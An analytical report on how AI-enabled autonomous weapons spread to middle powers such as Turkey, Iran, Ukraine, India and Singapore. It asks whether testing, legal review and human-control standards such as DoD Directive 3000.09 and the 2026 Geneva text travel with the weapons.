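# How AI-Enabled Autonomous Weapons Spread to Middle Powers, and Whether Testing and Human-Control Standards Follow

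## Autonomous targeting, middle powers and assurance: what the words mean

An autonomous weapon is one that, once a person has activated it, can select and engage (attack) a target without further human action. Armed forces want such weapons partly because a drone that depends on a pilot's radio signal is useless once the enemy jams the signal, while a drone with its own targeting software can carry on. Software also reacts faster than people do, and a soldier who doesn't have to steer each weapon can launch more of them. Critics reply that software can mistake a farm truck for a troop carrier, that the people who launched the weapon may be unable to call it back, and that it is then hard to say who is responsible for the deaths.

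Most of the public argument concerns the United States, China and Russia. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, Creutz (2026) also counts Israel and South Korea among the heavy investors. Exports began before the current excitement about artificial intelligence. Israel has reportedly sold the Harpy, an expendable drone that attacks radars, to Chile, China, India, South Korea and Turkey, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Discussions Concerning Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress.

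A state can buy, copy or build such a weapon without having the trial records, the training, or the rules on who may use it and when. Together these are called assurance, meaning the evidence and procedures that justify confidence that a weapon will behave as intended and within the law. It is much harder to tell from public sources whether assurance spreads with the weapons than whether the weapons spread.

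### Who does what in an attack

In an attack, a person or software must find an object, identify it, select it as the target, and engage it. Selection matters most legally because international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, requires the attacker to judge whether the object is a military target and whether the likely harm to nearby civilians would be excessive. Both judgements depend on the particular object and moment.

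People and software can share the steps in many ways, but four arrangements account for most of the weapons in dispute.

| Arrangement | Find | Identify | Select | Engage | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Person | Person | Person | Person | No |
| Terminal guidance onto a target a person chose | Person | Person | Person | Software, after a person orders the attack | Generally no |
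| Search for a class of targets inside a set area | Software | Software | Software | Software | Yes |
| Homing on radar signals | Software | Software | Software | Software | Yes |

Under remote control, a pilot watches video from the aircraft and makes every decision about the target. Most armed drones (reusable uncrewed aircraft that carry weapons) work this way. So do many loitering munitions, single-use weapons that circle while someone looks for a target, then strike by exploding. Software may keep the aircraft level or fly it along a route, but it does not choose the target.

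With terminal guidance, the operator finds and chooses the target, and software controls the last stretch of the flight. The software tracks the chosen object and steers into it, even if the radio link drops. The main risk is that it loses the object and locks onto a nearby one. One-way attack drones fly long distances to a location that someone usually sets before launch, so they are closer to terminal guidance than to weapons that search for their own targets. They will hit whatever is there when they arrive.

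When a weapon searches for a class of targets, the operator names a kind of object (armoured vehicles, say), an area and perhaps a time limit, then launches it without anyone having seen the particular vehicle it will hit. *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the body that promotes the laws of war, gives an example of what can go wrong. An army borrows a civilian bus to move soldiers, then returns it to ordinary service before the strike. A weapon sent after that type of vehicle would hit a bus full of civilians. The ICRC therefore wants states to confine autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, and to ban those that target people.

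Radar homing divides the work in the same way. The weapon detects emissions that match a stored description of a military radar and flies toward the source. Recognition is far easier than with a camera because few civilian objects transmit anything similar, but the signal does not show who is standing beside the antenna. The Harpy's manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, calls it fully autonomous, and some analysts agree. The Harpy illustrates that autonomy and artificial intelligence are separate properties. As Creutz notes, a weapon can act autonomously by following a fixed sequence that its designers wrote in advance.

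Officials often say a human is "in the loop" when a person must approve each use of force, "on the loop" when a person monitors the weapon and can step in, and "out of the loop" when nobody can intervene after launch. These terms don't specify what the person can see or how long they have to act. For example, an operator supervising twenty drones as they search for targets is formally on the loop, even if they have little time to assess each target.

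### Where the line falls

No treaty defines an autonomous weapon. The nearest thing to an agreed definition is a characterisation that a Group of Governmental Experts in Geneva provisionally agreed on in November 2024. The group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with indiscriminate or needlessly cruel effects. The characterisation covers any integrated combination of weapons and technological components that can "identify and/or select, and engage a target" without a human user intervening in those tasks. The US Department of Defense's definition covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. The Congressional Research Service compares the two and notes that both depend on the operator's role, not on how sophisticated the technology is. *Towards Multilateral Policy on Autonomous Weapon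 Systems* (Blanchard and Goussac, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, similarly defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention.

The "and/or" in the 2024 wording is a problem because, read literally, it covers a weapon that identifies and attacks an object even when a person selected it. Terminal guidance comes close to this, since the software has to keep recognising the chosen tank as the picture changes. By December 2025 the experts had replaced the phrase. In the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's working draft, a weapon must "identify, select, and engage" without human intervention to meet the definition. It still meets the definition if a human operator has set the parameters of its targets. An order to attack any tank in a valley for the next hour therefore leaves the weapon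 autonomous, whereas an order to attack one particular tank on the operator's screen does not.

The group adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Before the adoption, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained for the record how to read the definition. According to the transcript, a weapon falls outside the definition when it attacks a "specific group of targets" that the people responsible for the attack have determined, such as a formation they have identified. It falls inside if they name only a category and the system determines which objects within it to attack.

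Several delegations had thought this exclusion too generous. Ireland's delegate, in a session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), called it a loophole because an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer and farther a weapon travels. Bangladesh wanted the wording to make plain that a human had picked each individual target. The Irish objection seems right for a weapon that flies for an hour toward a column of vehicles, but much weaker for terminal guidance that takes over for the final seconds.

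### One airframe, two answers

Two small drones from the same production line can have the same camera, motor and warhead but different software. The first can follow only an object that an operator has marked. The second can also compare what its camera sees with a stored class of targets and attack a match, so only the second is an autonomous weapon. An observer on the ground could not tell them apart, and a software update could turn the first into the second.

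A drone that can switch between both modes is harder to classify. In den Bosch told the delegates that it counts as an autonomous weapon even on a day when the operator flies it by hand, because the definition concerns what a system "is capable of". The group had declined to adopt proposals based on the purpose or primary function of the design.

A weapon that can select its own targets may not have done so in a given strike, because that depends on the setting in use at the time. A manufacturer's brochure may be good evidence of capability, but to learn which mode an operator used, an investigator needs the weapon's logs or the operator's testimony. Wreckage alone is rarely enough. This distinction matters for claims that an autonomous weapon has already killed someone. Creutz reviews the best-known incidents and concludes that it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed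 people in battle. It makes sense to call a weapon autonomous if its software can select targets, and to call a strike autonomous only if the software did select the target. "Autonomous targeting" is a broader term for the use of software to find, identify, select or home in on a target, including terminal guidance.

### Middle powers

Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is. Some rank states by wealth, population and arms. Others go by conduct and reserve the label for countries such as Canada and Australia that prefer to work through coalitions and institutions. The material definition is more useful for studying the spread of weapons. Here, a middle power is a state well below the United States and China in military resources but able to shape its region and to make or choose its own weapons. The ability to make or choose weapons matters most because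 no single supplier's rules bind such a state. If one seller refuses or sets conditions the state dislikes, it can go to another or start its own production.

Seven states make good cases because they came to these weapons, or are coming to them, by different routes:

- Turkey designs and exports its own drones, including the Kargu-2, the weapon at the centre of the most famous claim of an autonomous attack.
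- Iran built a drone industry under sanctions, and its designs have travelled to other forces.
- Ukraine is fighting a war that Creutz describes as a testing laboratory for military technology.
- India and Pakistan arm against each other and draw on competing foreign suppliers.
- South Korea has reportedly bought the Harpy and also invests heavily in weapons of its own.
- Singapore has money and engineers but a small population from which to draw soldiers, which is a standing reason to substitute machines for people. It has fought no war in which to try them.

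The label fits some of these countries better than others. India has nuclear weapons and one of the world's largest defence budgets, and many analysts would call it a great power or close to one. Singapore usually describes itself as a small state. Israel would also qualify as a middle power, but it matters here mainly as a seller.

The seven also disagree on regulation. In early 2025, the Congressional Research Service listed Pakistan among the supporters of a pre-emptive ban and India, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents. All seven already have these weapons or are well placed to get them, so their experience can show what happened to assurance along the way, but it reveals little about states that considered the same weapons and declined.

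### Five things that can travel with a weapon

Assurance is too vague a word to check a case against. It breaks down into five items, each of which a state may or may not have when the weapon enters service:

1. test evidence;
2. a stated range of safe operating conditions;
3. operator training;
4. legal review;
5. rules on human control.

The December 2025 GGE on LAWS draft covers all of them in some form. It is not a treaty, and JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that states left the November 2026 review conference without a mandate to negotiate one. The list is therefore a standard for comparison, and only parts of it restate existing legal duties. It is harder to apply because armed forces seldom publish test results, so a lack of public evidence that a state tested its weapon is weak evidence that it failed to.

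Test evidence comes from test and evaluation, which means running trials that measure how a weapon performs under stated conditions and analysing the results. For an autonomous weapon, the important figures are how often the software finds the right target, how often it misses, and how often it attacks the wrong thing. The rarer an error is, the more trials it takes to measure. Software that performs well on a clear day at a test range may do badly in smoke or among civilian traffic, so the draft asks for realistic simulations of use in the field, and the ICRC has urged states to keep a requirement for testing in realistic and variable environments. A buyer would want the underlying data, but makers have commercial reasons not to share it. Turkey's delegate accepted the Geneva text but insisted that it should not be read as requiring states to share proprietary technology, source code or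 training data.

A stated range of safe operating conditions lists the terrain, weather, types of target and amount of civilian activity for which test evidence gives the maker reason to trust the weapon. It may take up only a few pages of a manual, so it is perhaps the easiest of the five to pass on. It also has direct legal consequences. The draft prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon whose effects its users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a commander who does not know the conditions in which the software stops working can anticipate little about those effects.

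For assurance, operator training covers more than how to launch and steer the weapon. The draft calls for training both the crew and the chain of command in the capabilities and limitations of the autonomous functions. One purpose is to counter automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement. A crew that has only seen the weapon succeed, for instance in a seller's demonstration, is badly prepared to doubt it.

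Legal review has the firmest basis in law. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires each member state to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The duty applies when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon. The inclusion of acquisition is especially important for middle powers because a buyer cannot rely on the seller's review, since the two may have different legal obligations and may plan to use the weapon differently. The article does not prescribe a method or require a state to publish its findings. Software can also change after the review, so the draft asks states to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets.

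As a treaty rule, Article 36 binds only states that have joined the protocol, and of the seven states above, only South Korea and Ukraine have. Turkey's delegate said in Geneva that Turkey would conduct legal reviews according to its own obligations, and that its acceptance of the text did not concede that the rules bind every state as customary law. A state outside the protocol may still review its weapons, as the United States does. But outsiders cannot infer from a treaty obligation that the other five states have reviewed theirs.

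Rules on human control concern people's ability to understand, limit, supervise and stop a weapon's use of force. In the Geneva draft, they include limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. They also include a responsible chain of command, a way to deactivate the weapon in time, and a ban on the system significantly changing its mission without human intervention. States disagree about how much these rules require. Turkey accepts the language on the understanding that it does not mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

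Some of these rules can come with the weapon. A manufacturer can build in a boundary or a self-destruct timer, and a seller can add an end-use condition, which limits how the buyer may use the weapon or pass it on. The buyer's own armed forces have to write, teach and enforce other rules, such as one that lets only a senior officer authorise a search for a class of targets, and only in places where there are no civilians.

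## The United States and its allies: the testing and human-control rules others could adopt

Any defence ministry that wants rules for autonomous weapons can download and copy those of the United States, which has had a public policy since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), covers all five items that make up assurance. The institutions behind the text are harder to copy. They include test ranges, trained evaluators and officials with the standing to refuse a weapon that a general wants. Since 2025 the United States has been cutting some of those institutions.

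### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive binds everyone in the department who designs, buys, tests, fields or uses weapons with autonomous functions. It does not cover mines, cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. It is an internal order, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

The best-known requirement of the US Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy is that weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. This does not mean that a person must approve every attack, though many people read it that way. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, pointed out that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor contains the phrase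 "human in the loop". Both points still hold for the 2023 text.

The directive does not define "appropriate". A commander who sends a weapon to attack armoured vehicles in a stretch of desert for an hour could be said to exercise judgement when he picks the place, the hour and the type of target, even though he never sees the vehicle it hits. The argument for this wording is that one fixed rule would not suit every weapon. A gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship has seconds to act, and it would be useless if a sailor had to approve each shot. The trouble is that an official could call almost any arrangement appropriate, and nobody outside the department could show that he was wrong. A state that borrowed only the phrase would gain very little. The useful part is the procedure around it, which has five steps:

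1. Staff decide whether the weapon is autonomous at all. If a person selects the individual target or a specific group of targets, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous and skips the senior review. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific group, but a model of tank is only a class. The chair of the Geneva talks drew nearly the same line in September 2026.
2. Before full development begins, three senior officials review the design: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the weapon will keep to the area and time its commander intended, and that otherwise it will break off or ask for instructions. They also check that the design accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets, that a test plan exists, and that lawyers have done a preliminary review.
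3. The armed service that owns the weapon tests it in realistic conditions, against an opponent who adapts and takes countermeasures. Testers must also confirm that engineers can reprogram the software quickly.
4. Before troops receive the weapon, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research under secretary's place and the three officials review it again. They look at the test results, the training and a completed legal review. They also check that trained operators can understand the controls, see what the weapon is doing and switch its functions off.
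5. After fielding, the service monitors the weapon and retests it when the software changes. If the algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures move well outside what the officials approved, the weapon goes through both reviews again.

Some autonomous weapons skip the two senior reviews, mainly operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones and attack only equipment. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews when there is urgent military need. On paper, the weapon must still be tested and examined by lawyers even then. A state at war would do well to copy that rule, because war is when commanders most want to skip tests. American legislators have drafted a provision, collected in ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, that would require the secretary to notify Congress of each waiver within 30 days and explain it.

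The directive makes the research under secretary responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it does not set any. Its definition of failure refers to reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" without giving a figure, and adds that this does not mean never engaging targets. Two countries could therefore adopt the same text and tolerate very different error rates.

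Everyone who checks a weapon under this procedure works for the department, and outsiders rarely see the results. Human Rights Watch (2023) reported that, as of 2019, no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review that the 2012 version created. In January 2023, an official told the group's researchers and others that he could not comment on individual systems. DefenseScoop (2023) got no more information that October, after the revised directive had taken effect. There may have been no reviews, or there may have been several that the Pentagon did not disclose. A foreign ministry can copy the procedure but has no published example of a completed review to learn from.

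The revision changed little of substance. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of it, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). Experts said in a later Breaking Defense article (2023) that the new flow chart and a working group to guide officials had turned a vague process into one that people could follow. That is an advantage for a smaller ministry, since a flow chart costs almost nothing to adapt.

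The directive refers American officials to existing rules on technology security and disclosure for exports. It gives foreign buyers no right to the test data, the training or the legal review. Human Rights Watch correctly complained that the directive does nothing to curb the spread of autonomous weapons, although it was never an export law.

### What the allies have written

The United States promoted its approach abroad through the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented a first version in February 2023 at the first REAIM summit on military AI and published a revised text that November. Nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, including South Korea, Singapore, Turkey and Ukraine, but not India, Iran or Pakistan. The declaration calls for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, training that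 guards against automation bias, senior oversight of the most consequential uses, and a way to shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. No one checks whether states keep these pledges, and governments don't need a test range to endorse them.

Britain's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in November 2024, is an instruction to the Ministry of Defence and the armed forces that covers all military AI, from targeting software to stock control. Senior officers in each main part of the ministry are responsible for the ethical risks of AI there, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level. The British rule is based on how much harm the AI could do, rather than on who picks the target, as the American rule is. It therefore covers software that advises a commander without firing anything, but it could miss an older weapon such as the radar-homing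 Harpy, which may involve no AI. British lawyers would still have to review such a weapon under Article 36.

Japan's defence ministry issued guidelines in June 2025 for research and development of equipment that uses AI. Officials sort projects into high and low risk by how much the AI influences the equipment's destructive effect. High-risk projects go through a legal and policy review and then a technical one. The ministry will not develop a lethal weapon that operates with no human involvement, which goes further than the United States does. Because the guidelines concern development, they are less useful for finished weapons bought abroad.

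Australia has no single published rule as detailed as the American directive. It has long reviewed new weapons under Article 36, and in 2019 it gave the Geneva experts a paper describing what it called a system of control. In this system, human control builds up in layers, from design requirements and testing through operator training to the orders for a particular mission. Under this view, a person who doesn't approve each attack may still be in control if the earlier layers worked, so the approach depends heavily on testing and training.

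NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021, including lawfulness, reliability and the ability to disengage a system. It set up a review board in 2022 to help members put them into practice. The principles apply to Turkey as a member, but the board has no power to inspect a national weapons programme.

| Framework | Whom it binds | Who checks | Exports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | US Department of Defense | Senior officials of the department | Left to existing transfer rules |
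| Political Declaration | No one legally; endorsing states make a political pledge | No one | Not covered |
| JSP 936 | British defence ministry and armed forces | The ministry's own officials, with ministers for the gravest cases | Left to separate licensing |
| Japanese guidelines | The defence ministry's development projects | Reviewers for the ministry | Left to separate transfer rules |
| Australian weapons reviews | Australia, through Article 36 | Defence lawyers | Cover weapons for Australia's own use |
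| NATO principles | No one legally; members make a political pledge | Members themselves, with advice from the board | Not covered |

None of the six rules requires a seller to hand over evidence that a weapon works. Each covers a country's own forces, and the buyer has to adopt a matching rule of its own.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I ought to fill part of that gap, since it requires the more than 170 states that have joined the protocol to review the weapons they acquire. But researchers have usually found about 20 or fewer states with a regular review procedure, including Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and the United States. The real number is probably higher, because a state can review weapons without announcing it, but it is unlikely to be near 170. The lack of test results is a bigger obstacle than the cost of lawyers, since most countries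 would need only a small office. Lawyers cannot judge whether a weapon will distinguish soldiers' trucks from farmers' trucks without knowing its error rate.

### What it costs to measure an error rate

Test results don't transfer automatically from the range to the battlefield. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides assurance into a claim about the system, evidence that bears on the claim, and an argument for why evidence from test conditions supports a claim about the system in the field. That argument is only as good as the match between test and field conditions. The paper covers AI agents that help run command posts. These agents are harder to test than a drone's camera software because they build up memory and change as they work, but the reasoning about matching conditions applies equally to the drone.

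Suppose an army wants to claim with 95% confidence that its software mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one less than 1% of the time. Testers show the software civilian vehicles and count its mistakes. If the true error rate were exactly 1%, the chance of *n* trials without a mistake would be 0.99ⁿ. That chance must be no more than 5%, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln 0.99, or about 298.1. The testers therefore need 299 trials with no mistakes, or 473 trials in total if the software makes one mistake.

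Even good software can easily fail this test. A system with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, has a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a mistake. At an error rate of 0.1%, the chance is 74%. To avoid rejecting good weapons, an army has to plan a longer test that allows some errors.

The trials also have to be independent. Three hundred video frames of the same parked van are closer to one trial than to 300, so each trial needs a different vehicle, angle or scene. The result holds only for the conditions tested, and snow, dust or a net over the roof can change how a truck looks. Three kinds of terrain, four seasons and two styles of enemy camouflage make 24 combinations, so 299 trials for each would total 7,176. Good experimental design can reduce the total by varying several conditions at once. Simulation can add trials cheaply, but testers must then show that the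 simulated trucks are a fair substitute for real ones. The enemy can also deliberately make the results unreliable by repainting its vehicles a week after the test. The last step in Directive 3000.09 addresses such changes, since a new environment or new countermeasures can send a weapon back for review.

Testers must also use the software that will fly on the drone. Steckler (2026) reports in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment study, that the best object-detection models that run on small onboard computers perform roughly 30% worse than their laboratory versions. A seller's figures for the laboratory version are therefore a poor guide to the drone's performance.

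Steckler cites an estimate from the research organisation RAND that testing takes 21% of development costs for fixed-wing aircraft and 15% for guided weapons. The time it takes can be a greater burden than the money. The US Navy ordered the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, under an urgent request in 2012 and flew it a year later, but did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give the aircraft up. By contrast, the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field cheap drones fast, chose the Switchblade, a loitering munition, after limited early testing. The weapon underperformed in Ukraine because it was not ready for the jamming there.

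A middle power has a smaller budget to cover these costs, and probably fewer weapons of each type to spread them across. If several buyers of the same weapon pooled their trial results, each would pay for fewer trials. They would need the maker's consent, and results from a desert would not help much in a rainforest.

### When most of the vehicles are civilian

Even an accurately measured error rate can mislead a commander who doesn't account for how many civilians are nearby. In an area with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, software that detects 90% of military vehicles and mistakes 1% of civilian vehicles for military ones would, on average, flag 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones. More than half the vehicles on its target list would be civilian.

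The same software does far better where there is little traffic:

| Civilian vehicles in the area | Correct identifications | Wrong identifications | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.1 on average | 99% |
| 100 | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Better software helps. For 90% of its military identifications in the busy area to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.1%, and demonstrating that rate with the same confidence would take 2,995 trials without an error. Engineers can also make the software more cautious, but it would then miss more of the real military vehicles.

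The easier remedy is to restrict where the weapon may search for targets. That works only if the commander knows roughly how many civilian vehicles are in the area, and that number can rise suddenly when a market opens or people start to flee. A person who checks each identification could also catch mistakes, but automation bias weakens this check. A crew that has spent a month in empty country, where the software was right almost every time, will tend to trust it on the first day in a town.

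Real errors cluster more than these do. Software that confuses one common model of farm truck with an army truck will do it repeatedly. But software may also avoid some errors by using clues such as vehicles moving in a column. The arithmetic still shows why a single accuracy figure in a brochure is nearly useless to a buyer, who needs the false-alarm rate, the conditions of the trials and some idea of local traffic.

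### What has changed in Washington since 2025

In May 2025 the Pentagon ordered cuts of nearly 74% to the staff and 80% to the budget of the office of its Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to Steckler. Under Directive 3000.09 this office judges whether the autonomous weapons it oversees have passed rigorous and realistic tests, and it approves the test plans for the largest programmes. The armed services run most of the tests themselves, so the cuts mainly weakened the office's review of them, which was probably the check in the directive most independent of the people who wanted the weapon.

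Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth justified the cuts by saying that the office did redundant work the law did not require, which slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected to save more than $300 million a year. Two former directors of testing, whom Steckler quotes, warned that the forces could end up with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". A report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, partly supports both sides. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) describes the report's 13 recommendations, which aim to get weapons to troops faster by improving testing policy.

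Steckler accepts part of the Pentagon's case. A cheap drone that a person steers can go to the front after brief trials, because troops will stop using it if it fails. That reasoning is much weaker for a weapon that selects its own targets, because the people harmed by a false alarm are often civilians, who have no say in whether the army keeps using it.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy put still more emphasis on speed. Hiebert's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* quotes its calls for an "AI-first" force and for "aggressively identifying and eliminating bureaucratic barriers". The strategy also required companies that sell AI models to the Pentagon to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

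That last rule led to a dispute with Anthropic, which refused to license its Claude models for mass surveillance at home or for fully autonomous lethal weapons. Hiebert reports that the refusal on weapons would hold only until the models could be relied on not to fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors. OpenAI signed a replacement deal the same day. Its national security chief said that OpenAI would supply models only through the cloud, and that this would keep them from being built into weapons.

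The Pentagon said it did not want weapons that operated without human involvement, and that a private company had no business dictating terms to the armed forces. This argument has some merit. Voters can remove a government but not a software firm, and a supplier that can withdraw its product in the middle of an operation has more power over soldiers than most people would want. But Anthropic's objection on weapons was about reliability, and the words "any lawful use" do not answer it, because a mission can be lawful while the software is unfit for it. Judging fitness requires test evidence, and the Pentagon had just shrunk the office that assessed such evidence.

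President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It orders agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's approval. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* notes that this applies even when the company has safety concerns. The memorandum blames earlier administrations for undue bureaucracy and accuses rivals of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. It still requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and agencies must test them and write standard methods for doing so.

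The same memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required yearly reviews of it. Freedberg (2026), in *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle*, called the changes a sweeping revision of the previous administration's guardrails. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a rushed update could compress testing and limit commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Outside analysts disagreed about how much needed rewriting. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommended definitions that cover the whole chain of software leading to an attack, while Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* recommended a lighter update.

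The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. In early December the 2023 text still appeared to be the latest public version, so it remains the version other states can copy. A yearly review could keep the rules in step with the technology, but frequent changes could make it harder for allies to base their own procedures on them.

The Pentagon is working to field more autonomous weapons. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, and it is due to begin work on 1 October 2027, according to an internal memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to build cheap uncrewed systems rapidly and in quantity. In October a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's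 guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). A foreign government that buys an American autonomous weapon now has more reason to ask which version of the software the Americans tested, and in what terrain. It should also set aside money for its own trials.

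## Armed drones from 1994 to 2023: which states acquired them and why

Armed drones are far easier to count than autonomous weapons, whose defining software can't be seen from outside. An armed drone the size of a light aircraft needs somewhere to take off, shows up in satellite photographs and often appears in national day parades. Researchers have traced who sought and owned armed drones back to 1994, so these drones offer the best available test of theories about how weapons of this kind spread. *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026), a list updated by the British campaign group Drone Wars UK, names 54 owners as of November 2026. MALE stands for medium altitude, long endurance, and the list excludes drones that fly only once.

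That omission limits the comparison. *No Monopoly Left* (Goxho, 2026) contrasts the American drones that circled for hours before firing a single missile at a chosen person with the drones in Ukraine, which both armies use up like artillery shells. A state that wants thousands of disposable drones needs factories more than runways, and it can add autonomous targeting by updating software. Autonomous weapons may therefore spread faster than armed drones did. But a government still has to want the weapon, pay for it, find a seller or build it, and train people to use it.

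### Three theories of diffusion

The American sociologist Everett Rogers began by studying why some Iowa farmers took up new products years before their neighbours. In *Diffusion of Innovations* (1962) he argued that five attributes of an innovation affect how fast people adopt it. All five apply to armed drones:

- Relative advantage is how much better the innovation is than whatever it replaces. An armed drone can watch a road for hours and then attack without risking a pilot.
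- Compatibility is how well it fits what adopters already do. An air force that patrols a border with light aircraft can give the same job to a drone.
- Complexity is how hard it is to use. After Niger received six Turkish drones in 2022, it was still training pilots and image analysts and building a base for them.
- Trialability is whether an adopter can start small. Albania and Tunisia each began with three drones.
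- Observability is whether others can see the results. Loitering munitions date from the late 1980s, but according to CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024), which the Center for a New American Security in Washington compiled, they attracted significant international interest only after Azerbaijan used them successfully against Armenia in 2020.

Rogers also observed that the total number of adopters usually follows an S-curve. Few people adopt an innovation at first because few have seen it work. Adoption speeds up as people learn from one another, then slows when most of those who want the innovation have it.

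In 1969 the marketing scholar Frank Bass turned the S-curve into an equation for forecasting sales of household appliances. Let F(t) be the share of potential adopters who have adopted by time t. The chance that someone who has not yet adopted does so at that moment is p + qF(t). The first number, p, covers reasons that have nothing to do with other adopters, such as an insurgency at home. The second, q, measures imitation, which for a state could mean copying a rival or learning from a neighbour's war. To get the rate of new adoption, multiply that chance by the share still without the product:

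(p + qF) × (1 − F)

If p is 0.01 and q is 0.25 per year, each state starts with a 1% chance of adopting in a year. Once 20% of states own the weapon, each remaining state's chance is 6%, and once half own it, 13.5%. New adoption rises from 1% of all states a year to a peak of nearly 7%, when 48% own the weapon. It then falls because fewer states are left to adopt, reaching about 4% by the time 80% own it.

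The Bass model assumes that everyone who decides to buy can do so. This is reasonable for refrigerators but less so for weapons, because a government that wants a weapon may find that nobody will sell it one.

The political scientist Michael Horowitz, who later ran the revision of Directive 3000.09, built a theory specifically for military innovations. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz 2018) summarises it. To adopt an innovation, a military needs money and the ability to reorganise, which together make up its adoption capacity. The amount of money needed depends on the price of the hardware and on whether the underlying technology is commercial or purely military. Reorganising is harder if the innovation changes what the force sees as its main job or threatens the standing of its elite, such as an air force's fighter pilots. The British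 navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but saw it as a way to provide spotter planes for battleships. The American and Japanese navies used it as a mobile airfield, and that innovation changed naval war.

In this theory, expensive innovations that need little reorganisation favour rich states, while cheap ones spread quickly among forces that can reorganise. Armed drones started out expensive and have become much cheaper. Canada's contract for 11 American SkyGuardians, with ground stations and initial weapons, is worth $1.8 billion, or about $164 million each. Croatia agreed to pay about $95 million for six Turkish Bayraktar TB2s with weapons, maintenance and training, or about $16 million each. The TB2 is smaller and less capable, but good enough for a government whose enemies have no air defences.

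### The argument that most states could not use them

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli thought price was the wrong thing to look at, and in *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016) they disputed the common assumption that military hardware spreads easily. Their summary for a general audience, *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (The Diplomat, 2016), argues that a good drone is hard to design and build. France, with one of the world's best defence industries, spent about 15 years on failed projects before it bought American Reapers in 2013. The summary also argues that a drone is of little use without satellites or data links, command centres, trained crews and a doctrine. They wrote that counting drones without looking at this support is like counting trains without looking at the railways.

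The brothers concluded that "only the most advanced and wealthiest countries" would field drones effective enough to shift the global balance of power. More than 80 countries already had drones, but most had weak ones. A few had carried out drone strikes, which did not impress the brothers. They pointed out that Iraq's first strike killed Iraqi soldiers instead of Islamic State fighters.

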